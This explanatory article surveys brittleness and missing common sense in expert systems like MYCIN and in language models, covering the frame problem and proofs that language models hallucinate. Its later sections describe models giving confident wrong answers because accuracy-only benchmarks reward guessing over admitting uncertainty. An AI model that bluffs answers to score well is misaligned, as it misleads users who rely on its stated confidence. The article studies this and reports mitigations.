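# Brittleness, missing common sense and weak social alignment in generative and symbolic AI

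## Two ways of building AI and the failures they share

An artificial intelligence (AI) system is brittle if its performance drops sharply when a case differs slightly from those its makers prepared it for. In the 1980s researchers used the word for expert systems, programs that work in one narrow field, such as treating blood infections, by applying if-then rules taken from specialists. Critics now also use it for language models, the neural networks behind chatbots, which train on huge amounts of text and answer questions on almost any subject.

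People build symbolic and generative AI systems in very different ways. They write the knowledge of a symbolic system, such as an expert system, by hand as explicit rules or logical statements. A generative model, such as a language model, acquires its knowledge during training and produces text, images or other output. Critics have nevertheless charged both with much the same failures: they break just outside familiar cases, state errors confidently, miss what any adult would take for granted, resist correction and misjudge the people they deal with. It is disputed whether these failures follow from how the systems are built or will fade as the systems improve, and the answer may differ from one failure to the next.

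On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, the most famous open problem in mathematics. He found the proof with Claude, the company's model. It was 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, and independent mathematicians confirmed the steps a day later (Williams, 2026, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*). Models from the same period still sometimes fail elementary questions, such as whether to walk or drive to a nearby car wash to get the car washed.

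### How an expert system works

The best-known expert system is MYCIN, which a group at Stanford University built in the 1970s to advise physicians on meningitis and bacterial infections of the blood. *The Context of the MYCIN Experiments* describes its two main parts. The knowledge base stores what specialists know, mostly as rules of the form "if A and B, then C". The inference engine is a general procedure that decides which rules to try and in what order.

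Two of MYCIN's own rules, slightly simplified, are enough to show the engine at work. Lecture slides from MIT reproduce the first, and Shortliffe, in *Details of the Consultation System*, gives the second:

- Rule 27: if the organism is gram-negative (a result of a standard staining test), is shaped like a rod and grows without oxygen, then there is suggestive evidence (0.7) that it is bacteroides.
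- Rule 60: if the organism is bacteroides, then recommend a drug from this list: clindamycin (0.99), chloramphenicol (0.99), erythromycin (0.57), tetracycline (0.28), carbenicillin (0.27).

The engine works backward from its goal of recommending a treatment. It searches for a rule whose "then" part names one and finds Rule 60. Rule 60 requires the organism's identity, which nobody has entered, so the engine searches for a rule that concludes an identity and finds Rule 27. No other rule in this small example can determine whether Rule 27's three conditions hold, so the program asks the physician about each one. If the answers are "gram-negative", "rod" and "anaerobic", Rule 27 fires and adds "bacteroides, 0.7" to the case record. This meets Rule 60's condition, and the drug list appears on the screen.

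The number 0.7 is a certainty factor, which expresses how strongly the evidence supports a conclusion on a scale from −1 to +1 but is not a probability. University of Texas' *Rule-Based Expert Systems* summarizes the procedure without these numbers. The program first looks for the goal among the known facts. If the goal isn't there, the program finds a rule that concludes it and tries to establish each of the rule's conditions in the same way. If that fails, it asks the user. The full program did this with 200 rules in its original version and almost 500 by 1978.

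### McCarthy's complaint about MYCIN

When physicians used the expert system MYCIN as intended, it scored better than medical students, interns and practicing doctors, and about as well as specialists in bacterial disease. John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI research, acknowledged this but still chose MYCIN as an example of what was wrong with the field. *Some Expert Systems Need Common Sense* (McCarthy, 1983) calls expert systems "brittle", meaning that they are hard to extend "beyond the scope originally contemplated by their designers" and usually can't recognize their own limitations.

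When a user tells MYCIN that a patient has cholera bacteria in the intestines, it recommends two weeks of tetracycline and nothing else. McCarthy observed that the drug would presumably kill the bacteria, but that the patient would most likely die long before then, because cholera kills through loss of fluid. As the worked example above shows, MYCIN's rules lead from an organism to a drug. The program never works out what will happen to the patient while the drug takes effect, so it cannot detect that something else is more urgent.

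McCarthy (1986) noted in *Expert Systems and Common Sense* that if a user tells MYCIN the patient is dead, it replies "unrecognized response". It gave the same reply to a bacterium discovered after the program was completed. McCarthy cited the reply about the dead patient as a sign that MYCIN lacked ordinary knowledge of life and death. In the 1983 paper, he had also described its ontology, the set of things it can hold information about. This included bacteria, symptoms, tests, sites of infection, antibiotics and treatments, but not doctors, hospitals, illness or death.

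McCarthy did not conclude that MYCIN needed common sense. It was intended for use by physicians, who would supply whatever common sense the case required. A physician who reads "tetracycline" knows to treat the diarrhea as well. Chess programs also play well without common sense. The cholera answer hurt nobody, since MYCIN never went into routine use. The examples show what the program would do, and they suggest that brittleness becomes dangerous when the person relying on the system lacks the same knowledge the system lacks, or when nobody is checking.

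### How a language model is made

A current language model would have no trouble with the news that a patient had died, because the way developers make it does not limit it to a fixed list of things it can hold information about.

Developers of language models start with pre-training. Software cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the network assigns a probability to every token that might come next. Suppose the text is "the nurse took the patient's temperature" and the network is predicting the last word. If it gave "temperature" a probability of 0.5, the penalty is −ln 0.5, or about 0.7. If the probability was 0.01, the penalty is about 4.6. An algorithm then adjusts the network's weights, the numbers that set the strength of the connections between its units, so that the same prediction would receive a slightly smaller penalty. According to the *International AI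 Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, pre-training takes weeks or months and covers billions or trillions of examples.

To predict well across that much text, a network has to learn grammar, facts and a lot about how people behave. But the penalty measures only how well the prediction fits the text, so correctly predicting a popular misconception scores as well as correctly predicting a truth.

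The product of pre-training continues any text it receives and is not yet much use as an assistant. Post-training makes it one, typically with several methods:

- Developers train the model further on sample instructions paired with good responses.
- People compare pairs of answers and mark the better one. A separate network learns to predict their choices, and its score becomes a reward that makes similar answers more likely in future.
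- For mathematics and programming, a fixed procedure checks the model's output against a known answer, and correct output earns the reward. *Reinforcement Learning on Pre-Training Data* (2025) describes this as the more recent method of the two that use rewards.

Most requests have no answer key, though. No procedure can look up whether a letter of condolence will comfort or offend its reader. For such tasks, developers have begun to write rubrics, which are lists of explicit criteria that another language model scores one at a time. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) points out that the training then depends heavily on the quality of the scoring model.

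Developers have also trained recent models to write out intermediate steps before they answer. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls such models reasoning systems and credits them with large gains in mathematics, programming and science. It also describes current models' abilities as "jagged" because the same model can excel on a difficult benchmark and fail a basic task.

### Stefik and Price's charge against both approaches

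In *Bootstrapping Developmental AIs* (2023), Mark Stefik and Robert Price of the Palo Alto Research Center brought together the complaints about hand-built and generative systems. They argued that hand-built systems are brittle even within narrow fields, and that generative systems make strange mistakes and fail to detect them. They also argued that neither kind is easy to instruct, that both fail to use common sense, and that both have abstract knowledge without social alignment, meaning roughly a fit with the people around them.

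Stefik and Price trace these faults to how the systems acquire what they know. Engineers put knowledge into a symbolic system piece by piece, for situations they can foresee, and only a team of experts can update it. A generative model takes in vast amounts of human writing out of context, with no record of where a claim came from, whether the source deserved trust or which claims can safely go together. They compare such models to pedantic children with book knowledge and no real experience. They argue that neither kind of system learns from its own dealings with things and people, and they propose to fix this by building systems that develop as infants do.

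Stefik and Price's 2023 position paper draws on other people's results and does not test its diagnosis, so its claim that missing experience causes the failures is a hypothesis. The paper describes training as the reconstruction of missing pieces of text, which rewards text that looks plausible. That is a fair account of pre-training, but it leaves out the rewards for correct answers that have since become a standard part of training. The paper's complaint about instruction also needs qualifying, because chatbots plainly do follow instructions in ordinary English. Stefik and Price partly allow for this when they say that generative systems cannot update their picture of the world during an interaction except through the context, meaning the text of the current conversation.

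### Five failures

A system shows *brittleness* when it handles one case but fails on a close variant, so a tester needs both cases to demonstrate it. Failure on a very hard question shows only that the system has reached the limit of its ability. Brachman and Levesque (2022), in *Toward a New Science of Common Sense*, argue that the concept applies to rule-based systems and "equally well" to systems trained on large amounts of data. They cite image recognition programs that are usually accurate but sometimes misidentify an object in a way no person would.

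A *confident error* is a wrong answer given without any sign of doubt. Confident errors include invented facts, often called hallucinations. By contrast, a well-calibrated system's stated confidence matches its accuracy, so 80% of the answers it gives at 80% confidence are right. A system can therefore be wrong quite often and still be well calibrated. McCarthy's definition of "brittle" included both this failure and the first, but one can occur without the other, since a system might fail on an unfamiliar case and still report that the case was beyond its abilities.

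*Common sense* is the everyday knowledge of things, people and consequences that adults share, together with the ability to apply it unprompted. Brachman and Levesque emphasize the ability to apply it. Someone who tells a friend to use a little common sense wants the friend to use ordinary knowledge to decide what to do next, and a program could store millions of everyday facts without ever doing that. This diagnosis differs somewhat from Stefik and Price's. If the problem is recalling the right knowledge at the right moment, experience of the world may not be enough to fix it.

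*Instructability* is how easily people can tell a system something, correct it or teach it, and have it act on what they said and on what follows from it. MYCIN's builders wanted this from the start, and their first grant application, in 1973, proposed letting specialists teach the program new rules. Ten years later, McCarthy described the available ways of changing programs as "education by brain surgery". A user can correct a language model in a sentence, but the correction becomes part of the conversation and does not change the model's weights.

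*Social alignment* is the fit between a system's conduct and the goals, norms and shared understanding of the people it deals with. Stefik and Price give the example of a toddler who sees his father at a closet door with his arms full of presents and runs over to open it. The child has to understand that his father wants to put the presents away, needs both hands to hold them, will fail without help and would welcome it. McCarthy made a similar point when he wrote that an advanced MYCIN might need to know that patients won't take a bad-tasting medicine unless they are convinced they need it.

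Social alignment is easy to confuse with the alignment problem as most people in AI safety discuss it. The Association for Psychological Science's *Presidential Column* defines that problem as ensuring that an AI's goals do not conflict with human goals, and gives the example of philosopher Nick Bostrom's story of a machine that turns everything, including people, into paperclips. A system can be socially inept without having harmful goals, as MYCIN shows. A system that pursued harmful goals by manipulating people, on the other hand, would need to understand them very well. Progress on social alignment therefore does not guarantee safety in the wider sense.

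### What "structural" can mean

A structural failure is one that follows from how a kind of system is built or trained, so more data or computing power will not remove it. People use the word "structural" for claims of quite different strength.

The strongest claim is that the failure is *provable*, meaning that every system fitting a mathematical definition can be shown to fail in the stated way, whatever its size. A mistake in the proof or a single counterexample would defeat this claim, but more often the problem is the definition. A proof about systems that must answer every question doesn't apply to a system that can reply "I don't know". Even a sound and relevant proof may matter little if the errors it guarantees are very rare.

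A failure can also be *persistent*, meaning that it continues as developers add data and computing power to the same basic recipe, although nobody has proved that it must occur. Repeated tests would count against a claim of persistence if larger models failed less and less on questions too new to have been in their training data. Such tests are hard to interpret because developers seldom keep the recipe fixed. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, gains since January 2025 have come increasingly from post-training and from extra computing power at the time of use, and less from size alone. A new model's success on a test that an older one failed may therefore have little to do with its size.

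Claims that a failure will persist can also go out of date quickly. The same report, based on evidence published before December 2025, listed mathematics problems that need novel insight among the things most experts agreed AI could not do. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis came less than a year later. The list also included producing text free of false statements with very high reliability.

The most modest claim is that a failure is *removable only by redesign*, meaning that a change in training or design would fix it but growth would not. Stefik and Price make this kind of argument. It would be wrong if growth alone removed the failure, and their diagnosis would be doubtful if systems that did learn from experience kept failing in the same way. It is hard to decide what counts as a redesign. Rewarding a model for correct answers is a real departure from predicting the next word, and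 a defender of language models could reasonably say that the models of 2026 no longer have the design that Stefik and Price criticized in 2023.

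## Theoretical arguments that hand-written knowledge runs out

MYCIN could work without knowledge of most of the world because physicians supplied what it lacked. A program that had to act alone, in a kitchen or on a street, would need far more knowledge. Between the late 1960s and the 1980s, researchers and philosophers gave several reasons to doubt that people could ever write down enough of that knowledge.

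### The frame problem

In the late 1950s McCarthy proposed a program, the Advice Taker, that would store its knowledge as sentences of logic and deduce what to do. Such a program has to work out what the world will be like after each action it considers. In 1969 McCarthy and Patrick Hayes described a difficulty they called the frame problem. A statement of what an action changes does not imply that everything else stays the same, so the programmer has to state that as well.

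The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Frame Problem* illustrates this with a red object in a house. Someone paints it blue and then moves it to the garden. The program has rules that painting an object gives it a new color and that moving it gives it a new position. It can deduce that the object is now in the garden, but not that it is blue, because no rule excludes the possibility that the move changed its color. The programmer has to add further rules, called frame axioms, that moving an object doesn't change its color and that painting it doesn't change its position.

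Suppose a small world has 10 actions and 50 facts that can be true or false, and each action changes two of the facts. Describing the changes takes 20 statements. But each action leaves 48 facts unchanged, which makes 480 pairs of an action and an unaffected fact. Each pair needs two frame axioms, one for the fact staying true and one for it staying false, so the programmer has to write 960. Brachman and Levesque (2005), in *Actions*, put the general figure at about 2 × A × F for A actions and F facts, so doubling both roughly quadruples the number of axioms.

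The obvious remedy is a general rule that things stay as they are unless there is reason to think otherwise. Ordinary logic can't express such a rule because it is monotonic, meaning that a new premise never cancels an old conclusion. In everyday reasoning, new information can cancel a conclusion. McCarthy's *Common Sense Reasoning* (1983) gives the example of someone who knows that a friend has a car and decides to ask for a ride. The person drops the idea on learning that the car is being fixed, then takes it up again on learning that it will be ready in half an hour.

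Raymond Reiter's default reasoning, published in 1980, lets a program assume that something hasn't changed unless it knows otherwise. *The Dramatic True Story of the Frame Default* (Lifschitz, 2015) explains it with a room that has Alice in it when Bob enters. By default, the program concludes that anyone who was in the room before is still there, unless something it knows contradicts this. It therefore doesn't need a separate statement for every action that leaves Alice where she is.

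McCarthy tried a related method, circumscription, which treats each change as an abnormality and assumes as few abnormalities as the facts allow. Two researchers at Yale then found a counterexample. Someone loads a gun, waits and fires at a man named Fred, who should die. McCarthy's theory also allowed a story in which the gun somehow becomes unloaded during the wait and Fred survives. Both stories have one abnormal change after the gun is loaded, either Fred's death or the unloading, so a preference for fewer changes doesn't rule out the second.

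Reiter later found a simpler solution, which organizes the knowledge by fact instead of by action. Each fact F gets one "successor-state axiom":

F(x, do(a, s)) ≡ P(x, a, s) ∨ (F(x, s) ∧ ¬N(x, a, s))

Here do(a, s) is the situation that results from action a in situation s, P lists the ways an action can make F true of the object x, and N lists the ways it can make F false. In Brachman and Levesque's example, an object is broken after an action if it is fragile and the action was dropping it, if the action was setting off a bomb next to it, or if it was already broken and the action was not repairing it. The axiom doesn't mention painting, so painting doesn't break anything. In the small world above, 50 of these axioms replace all 980 statements about what changes and what doesn't.

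The solution assumes that every action has a definite outcome and that the lists of causes are complete. If the programmer forgot to list hammer blows as a cause of breakage, the program will conclude that a vase survives one. Thielscher (1999), in *From Situation Calculus to Fluent Calculus*, adds that the axioms solve only the problem of representation. The program still has to infer which facts carry over after every action, which can be slow.

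The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy nevertheless considers the technical frame problem "more-or-less solved". According to Lifschitz, a program from 2001 used Reiter's default to check whether the Space Shuttle could still maneuver after several parts of its control system had failed. The problem therefore turned out to be removable with a better logic, though not by writing more axioms.

### The problem of relevance

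In *Cognitive Wheels* (1984), Dennett argued that a deeper problem remained and illustrated it with three imaginary robots. Each robot has to rescue its spare battery, which sits on a wagon in a room with a time bomb. The first robot pulls the wagon out, but the bomb is on the wagon too. Its designers build a second robot that deduces the side effects of its plans. The bomb explodes when this robot has just proved that pulling out the wagon won't change the color of the walls. The third robot can tell relevant implications from irrelevant ones, but the bomb goes off while it is listing thousands of irrelevant ones to ignore.

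Dennett argued that a knowledgeable agent can use only a small part of what it knows at any moment, and has no time to find that part by examining everything. The philosopher Jerry Fodor added that nobody can say in advance what might turn out to matter. He called the difficulty "Hamlet's problem: when to stop thinking". Hayes rejected Fodor's account because he thought it had little to do with the original frame problem.

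Sperber and Wilson (1996), in *Fodor's Frame Problem and Relevance Theory*, replied that Fodor had set the standard too high, because people consider some of the relevant evidence but never all of it. In their example, a host decides to cook osso buco for Granny because she likes Italian food and raves about a restaurant known for the dish, but doesn't recall that she once complained about the quality of veal. They suggest that the mind favors whatever line of thought seems likely to yield the most new conclusions for the least effort.

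This is a good answer to the charge that relevance is an impossible problem, since people plainly get by, but it is less help to a programmer. Sperber and Wilson rely on attention and memory that evolution and learning have already shaped, so that what comes easily to mind is often useful. A hand-built program has no such history. Fodor similarly objected that appealing to human limits doesn't explain where to draw the boundary.

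### The qualification problem

The frame problem concerns what an action leaves unchanged, while the qualification problem concerns what must be true for the action to work. McCarthy's *Circumscription* (1980) gives the example of crossing a river in a rowboat. The oars and rowlocks must be present and unbroken, and they must fit each other. However many conditions the programmer adds, someone can think of another. A rule that omits the conditions is false, but one that lists very many of them is useless because the program would have to check each one before crossing.

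McCarthy illustrated the problem with a well-known puzzle in which three missionaries and three cannibals have to cross a river in a boat that seats two. He imagined a listener who proposes walking to a bridge half a mile upstream. When the puzzler rules out bridges, the listener suggests a helicopter, and on hearing the proper solution he objects that the boat might have a leak. The puzzle doesn't mention or exclude any of these possibilities, yet most people never consider them. McCarthy therefore doubted that probabilities would help, since people settle on the normal reading before they think of the alternatives, let alone estimate how likely they are.

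His solution was again circumscription. The programmer writes that a boat can cross a river unless something prevents its use, and the program assumes that the only obstacles are those its facts require. If A stands for the known facts and Q(x) means "x prevents the use of the boat", the formula is:

A(Φ) ∧ ∀x (Φ(x) → Q(x)) → ∀x (Q(x) → Φ(x))

Φ can be any property, and A(Φ) stands for the known facts with Φ in place of Q. Let Φ be a property that nothing has. If no known fact requires an obstacle, the facts remain true after the replacement, so the first condition holds. The second also holds, because nothing has Φ. The formula then implies that everything that prevents the use of the boat has Φ, so nothing prevents it. If the program learns of a leak and knows that a leak is an obstacle, the first condition fails and the program can no longer draw this conclusion.

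Circumscription lets a program act without checking every condition, but the program still needs facts about those conditions. If it has never been given the fact that leaks matter, it will set off in a leaking boat. McCarthy accepted that the conclusion is only as good as the facts behind it. He wrote that the method works as a rule of inference in a puzzle but is a rule of conjecture in life.

### The knowledge acquisition bottleneck

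Someone therefore has to supply the facts. *Learning Linear Causal Models* reports that the builders of expert systems got them by interviewing or testing specialists, and traces the idea of a "knowledge bottleneck" to a 1977 paper by Edward Feigenbaum. Many tasks had no specialist to interview, and where one existed, critics doubted that an interview could capture what the specialist knew. *Assessing Responses to Situated Cognition* describes the view that descriptions collected in advance matter less than what people work out while dealing with a problem.

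The if-then format made writing knowledge by hand harder. McCarthy's *Common Sense Knowledge* (1983) gives the example that colliding objects often make a noise. A person can use this fact to make a noise, avoid making one, explain a noise or explain why there wasn't one. An if-then rule covers only one of these uses, so each of the others needs its own rule.

New rules also interact with old ones. MYCIN's Rule 60 recommends drugs whenever the program has concluded that the organism is bacteroides. Suppose a specialist who is thinking only about diagnosis adds a rule that reaches this conclusion from a new set of findings. Rule 60 will now recommend drugs in those cases too, whether or not the drugs are suitable. A system with 500 rules contains 124,750 pairs. Most pairs don't interact, but the people who maintain the system have to know which ones do.

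Engineers had a practical answer in ripple-down rules, which *Assessing Responses to Situated Cognition* lists among several responses. When the system gets a case wrong, a specialist adds an exception that applies only where the faulty rule would otherwise have decided. This suits specialists, who find it easier to correct a particular mistake than to state general principles, and it keeps a correction from disturbing the rest of the system. But the system has to make each kind of mistake before anyone corrects it. That may be acceptable in a narrow field where a professional checks the output, but it is a poor way to cover everyday life, where new cases keep appearing.

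### Dreyfus's objection and the symbolic replies

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus thought that even unlimited interviewing would fail, because everyday know-how is not a body of facts. He argued that a fact is useful only to someone who sees that it is relevant, and that relevance depends on the situation. When a robot takes a cup from a cupboard, it matters that the cup can now be filled if the robot is making tea, but that the shelf underneath is now exposed if it is cleaning the cupboard. A programmer could write rules for recognizing each situation, but those rules would have to pick out its relevant features, which depend on a wider context that needs its own rules, and so on without end. Wheeler (2008) explains in *Cognition in Context* that Dreyfus blamed the frame problem partly on the assumption that intelligent behavior depends on internal representations of the world.

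Defenders of symbolic AI expected the regress to stop somewhere. Marvin Minsky and Roger Schank proposed stopping it with stored stereotypes of common situations, such as a meal in a restaurant, which determine what a program considers and fill in what is normal. Dennett thought that such programs did well when events matched the stereotype but recovered badly when they didn't. A designer could patch the program after each failure, but the program did not learn from the failure itself.

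Dennett also defended AI against Dreyfus. He pointed out that making a midnight snack seems to require no thought, yet he would have acted differently if told that the turkey was poisoned or the beer explosive. Such information must therefore affect what people do, and any theory of the mind has to explain how. Dreyfus's criticism of hand-written rules is stronger than his account of what should replace them. He held that familiarity with the world lets people see what is relevant, but, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, he didn't explain how.

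Brachman and Levesque, who both spent their careers in symbolic AI, later conceded part of the point, acknowledging that even the millions of facts in the long-running Cyc project were not enough. They describe common sense as what people fall back on when routine or expertise fails. People do most everyday things by habit, such as brushing their teeth or driving a familiar route. When something unusual happens, they use common sense, drawing on past experience to find a quick, plausible explanation or next step. If that doesn't work, they turn to slower, more careful analysis.

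On this account, an expert system is brittle because it has nothing to fall back on when its expertise does not apply. The account also holds that adding facts would not solve the problem of how a system recognizes that its routine no longer fits. Brachman and Levesque, unlike Dreyfus, still expect stored knowledge to be part of the answer. However, they offer a research program rather than a working design, and leave open how a machine would decide when to switch away from its routine.

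### Which arguments apply to learned systems

The count of frame axioms applies only to hand-written knowledge, since a language model has no list of logical sentences to which someone must add 960 more. The acquisition bottleneck is also a much smaller problem for language models, because training replaces the interviews. Part of the problem may remain, since knowledge that specialists never put into words may also be missing from written text.

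The qualification problem also applies to learned systems, in a different form. No training set can contain every circumstance that might spoil a plan, so these systems have to generalize to exceptions they have never seen. In the car wash question, for example, walking a short distance is usually sensible, unless the purpose of the trip requires the car. McCarthy's argument doesn't show that a system can't learn to account for such exceptions, so whether a model does has to be tested by experiment.

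Dennett's argument about relevance applies most directly to learned systems. He imagined that his second robot had learned the correct probability of every effect of its actions, including a probability of 0.997 that the bomb would stay on the wagon. The robot would still have to find that one fact among all the others in time. A model can therefore predict well and still fail to use what it has learned. For example, a model that advises walking to the car wash may well contain the fact that the car has to be there. But the argument doesn't prove that learned systems must fail, because a neural network doesn't search through a list of sentences, and training can improve how well it picks out what is relevant.

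Dreyfus's objection is the hardest to assess for language models. His complaint about explicit rules does not apply to them, since nobody writes their knowledge down as rules. But they acquire that knowledge largely from text, and Dreyfus thought that know-how came from dealing with the world. It remains an open question whether a system can learn what words are about from words alone. This question is close to what Stevan Harnad called the symbol grounding problem.

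## Theoretical arguments that generative models must make confident errors

Dreyfus's objection concerns what a system can learn from words alone. Several mathematical arguments instead assume that a language model learns its training text as well as possible, and conclude that it will still state some falsehoods. How well these arguments apply to the chatbots people use depends on their assumptions, which differ considerably.

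### Facts that appear only once

In *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, Kalai and Vempala (2023) imagined ideal conditions in which every training document is true and contains at most one fact, and the model writes without a prompt. The facts are arbitrary, in that no rule connects them. For example, someone can't work out whether a certain woman ate a tuna sandwich at a certain restaurant last Tuesday without having read about it. By contrast, anyone who knows arithmetic can work out that 572 is less than 120,523.

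The proof uses an estimate that goes back to Alan Turing. Suppose a birdwatcher has noted 100 birds, 20 of which belong to species she has noted only once. Turing's estimate is that the next bird has about a 20% chance of belonging to a species not yet on her list. Similarly, if 20% of the factual statements in a training set concern facts that appear exactly once, about 20% of the factual statements in further text of the same kind will concern facts that are not in the training set.

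A calibrated model has to match this. Calibration has a special sense here: statements that the model generates with a given probability must occur in real text with that same average frequency. The model therefore has to devote about 20% of its output to statements that weren't in its training data. It can't tell which of these are true, and false ones are far more numerous, so nearly all of that 20% will be false. With a probability of at least 99%:

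hallucination rate ≥ share of facts that appear once − miscalibration − 300 × (facts ÷ possible falsehoods) − 7/√n

Here n is the number of training documents. The last two terms are small if the training set is large and falsehoods vastly outnumber facts.

The proof gives no reason to expect errors about facts that appear many times in training text, or about arithmetic, and Kalai and Vempala warned against concluding that hallucination is inevitable. They also noted that the bound predicts few invented references, because most books and articles appear many times in training text, in indexes and on their authors' web pages, yet models of the time were notorious for inventing them. In *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, Miao and Kearns (2025) tested the theory on models they could control. The predicted pattern appeared, but its strength varied so much between models and datasets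 that they did not treat the formula as a precise forecast.

### Why generating is harder than judging

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, extended the result to models that receive questions and can reply "I don't know". They compared writing a valid statement with an easier task, judging whether a given statement is valid. In their imaginary test, half the statements are valid ones from real text and half are random errors. Any language model can take it: a statement counts as "judged valid" if the model gives it a probability above 1/E, where E is the number of possible errors. If V is the number of valid statements and δ measures miscalibration, then:

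error rate when generating ≥ 2 × error rate when judging − V/E − δ

A model can fail the test in two ways. The first is to give an error a probability above the threshold. That error makes up only 1/(2E) of the test, but the model generates it with a probability of more than 1/E, over twice as much. The second is to give valid statements too little probability. A calibrated model puts as much total probability below the threshold as real text does. Valid statements below the threshold can have a combined probability of at most V/E, so the rest goes to errors.

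Birthdays show the size of the effect. Suppose 100 million training examples each state someone's birthday, and 20 million of them concern people who appear only once. Every person has 364 possible wrong birthdays. For arbitrary facts like these, with a share s that appear once and N examples, the theorem becomes:

error rate ≥ s − 2/364 − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

The two middle terms are about 0.005 and 0.015, so a perfectly calibrated model will state a wrong birthday at least 18% of the time. The theorem also shows that some calibrated model will do so at most about 20% of the time, so the bound is nearly exact.

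The link to judging also covers errors with other causes. A trigram model, common in the 1980s, chooses each word using only the previous two. "She lost it and was completely out of" and "He lost it and was completely out of" both end in "out of", so the model has no basis for choosing between "her mind" and "his mind". Across the two sentences it errs at least half the time, however much text it trains on. A model that uses earlier words as well doesn't have this problem. DeepSeek-V3, a 2025 model, counted two or three Ds in "DEEPSEEK" in ten trials, probably because it processes tokens and not letters. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model from the same company, spelled out the word and counted one. Developers have since removed both kinds of failure by redesigning the models.

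No network design can supply a birthday that was missing from the training data, but a model can decline to give one. Kalai and colleagues therefore argue that hallucinations are inevitable only for base models, which have been through pre-training but not post-training. They describe a trivial system that never hallucinates: it answers a fixed set of questions from a database, does sums with a calculator and otherwise replies "I don't know". Their theorem implies that this system must be miscalibrated, but only in the sense that it doesn't generate statements at the rates they occur in real text. Its stated confidence could still match its accuracy perfectly.

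### New truths and limited memory

Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, proved that a model can't avoid errors by giving up calibration in Kalai and Vempala's framework. Errors there depend on whether the model says anything that wasn't in its training data. If at most one in a million unseen statements is true, then with 99% probability, at least 99.99% of the model's new output is false, whether or not it is calibrated and however much data it trained on.

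This result requires every unseen statement to be equally likely to be true. That assumption is reasonable for strangers' birthdays, but not for subjects in which known facts make some new statements more plausible. In *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data*, Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues (2026) point out that the assumption leaves a model practically no chance of discovering anything. They replace it with a "frontier" of unseen statements that the training data make plausible but neither confirm nor rule out. If statements on the frontier have a 50% chance of being true, a model that draws on them makes an average of one discovery for every falsehood. At 90%, it makes nine discoveries for every falsehood.

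They then trained models to propose chemical formulas and changes to DNA sequences, and varied the share of facts that appeared only once. The models made more correct new proposals when that share was higher, so the same facts that raise the bound on errors also raise the number of discoveries. The errors matter less when someone can check them, as when a laboratory can discard a bad formula, than when a patient may act on a wrong diagnosis.

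*Hallucination is a Consequence of Space-Optimality* (Guo and Li, 2026) gives a different argument for confident errors, based only on limited memory. In its setting, the model has seen every fact, every other statement counts as false, and the model is free to reject statements. If it must accept every fact but may wrongly accept a share ε of the falsehoods, it needs about log₂(1/ε) bits of memory per fact. That is 6.6 bits for an ε of 1% and 10 bits for 0.1%, so each halving of the false acceptances requires one more bit per fact.

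Guo and Li proved that under the usual training penalty, the best strategy for a model short of memory is to recognize all the facts and give some falsehoods exactly the same high confidence, rather than forget some facts or become less sure of everything. This may help explain the invented references that Kalai and Vempala's bound does not predict. The proof applies only to facts without a pattern that the model has to store in its own weights. A model that can look them up avoids this limit.

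### Scoring that rewards guessing

Post-training could teach a model to admit ignorance, but Kalai and colleagues argue that the tests developers use to judge their models discourage it. Most tests give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model that is 10% sure of an answer gains 0.1 points on average by guessing and 0 by abstaining, so it should always guess. If each error loses three points, the same guess averages 0.1 − 3 × 0.9 = −2.6 points. With a penalty of L points, guessing beats abstaining on average only when the chance of being right is above L/(1 + L), which is 75% for a penalty of three.

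In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) reviewed ten influential tests and found only one that gave any credit for expressing uncertainty. They also ran two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 factual questions. The older o4-mini got 20.6% right and 76.8% wrong. GPT-5-mini got 16.0% right and 20.8% wrong, and declined to answer the rest. o4-mini ranks first on accuracy, although it made nearly four times as many errors. If one point were deducted per error, o4-mini would score −56 out of 100 and GPT-5-mini −5.

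*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* also reports a test of a simple safeguard on four stronger models. Each model answered every question twice, compared its two answers and abstained if they disagreed.

| Model | Accuracy without safeguard | Accuracy with safeguard | Score with one-point penalty, without safeguard | Score with one-point penalty, with safeguard |
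|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 | 0.61 | 0.43 | 0.52 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 | 0.42 | 0.05 | 0.28 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 | 0.36 | 0.02 | 0.21 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 | 0.34 | 0.07 | 0.14 |

A developer would reject the safeguard if they looked only at accuracy, but adopt it if they penalized errors. The experiment doesn't show how developers actually choose, so the claim that scoring makes hallucination persist remains a plausible inference. Training experiments give it some support. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) reports the effect of giving models a moderate reward for "I don't know" during post-training. The models, particularly the larger ones, gave significantly fewer wrong answers without a severe loss of performance.

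OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* says that hallucinations are not inevitable, because models can abstain. The best current models often do. On Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026), a test that penalizes errors, when two Gemini 4 models didn't answer correctly, they gave a wrong answer only 4% of the time.

Better incentives solve only part of the problem. When the researchers told the four models in the table that they would lose three or nine points for an error, all four still scored below zero without the safeguard, so they would have done better by never answering. A model that is told the penalty still needs a good estimate of its chance of being right.

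### A proof that covers every program

In *Hallucination is Inevitable*, Xu and colleagues (2024) made the broader claim that every language model a computer can run will hallucinate. They used diagonalization, which Georg Cantor devised to show that some infinite sets are larger than others. They numbered all possible models and questions, then defined the correct answer to question 1 as anything other than model 1's answer, the correct answer to question 2 as anything other than model 2's answer, and so on. Every model is then wrong at least once. If the construction returns to each model infinitely often, every model is wrong infinitely often.

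*On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) concludes from this that hallucination is "pervasive rather than exceptional". That doesn't follow, because infinitely many errors can still be rare. A model that erred only on questions 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and so on would make just 13 errors in the first trillion questions. In *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible*, Suzuki and colleagues (2025) proved a stronger version of the theorem, in which one set of correct answers defeats every model, but argued that enough good training data can make errors arbitrarily rare.

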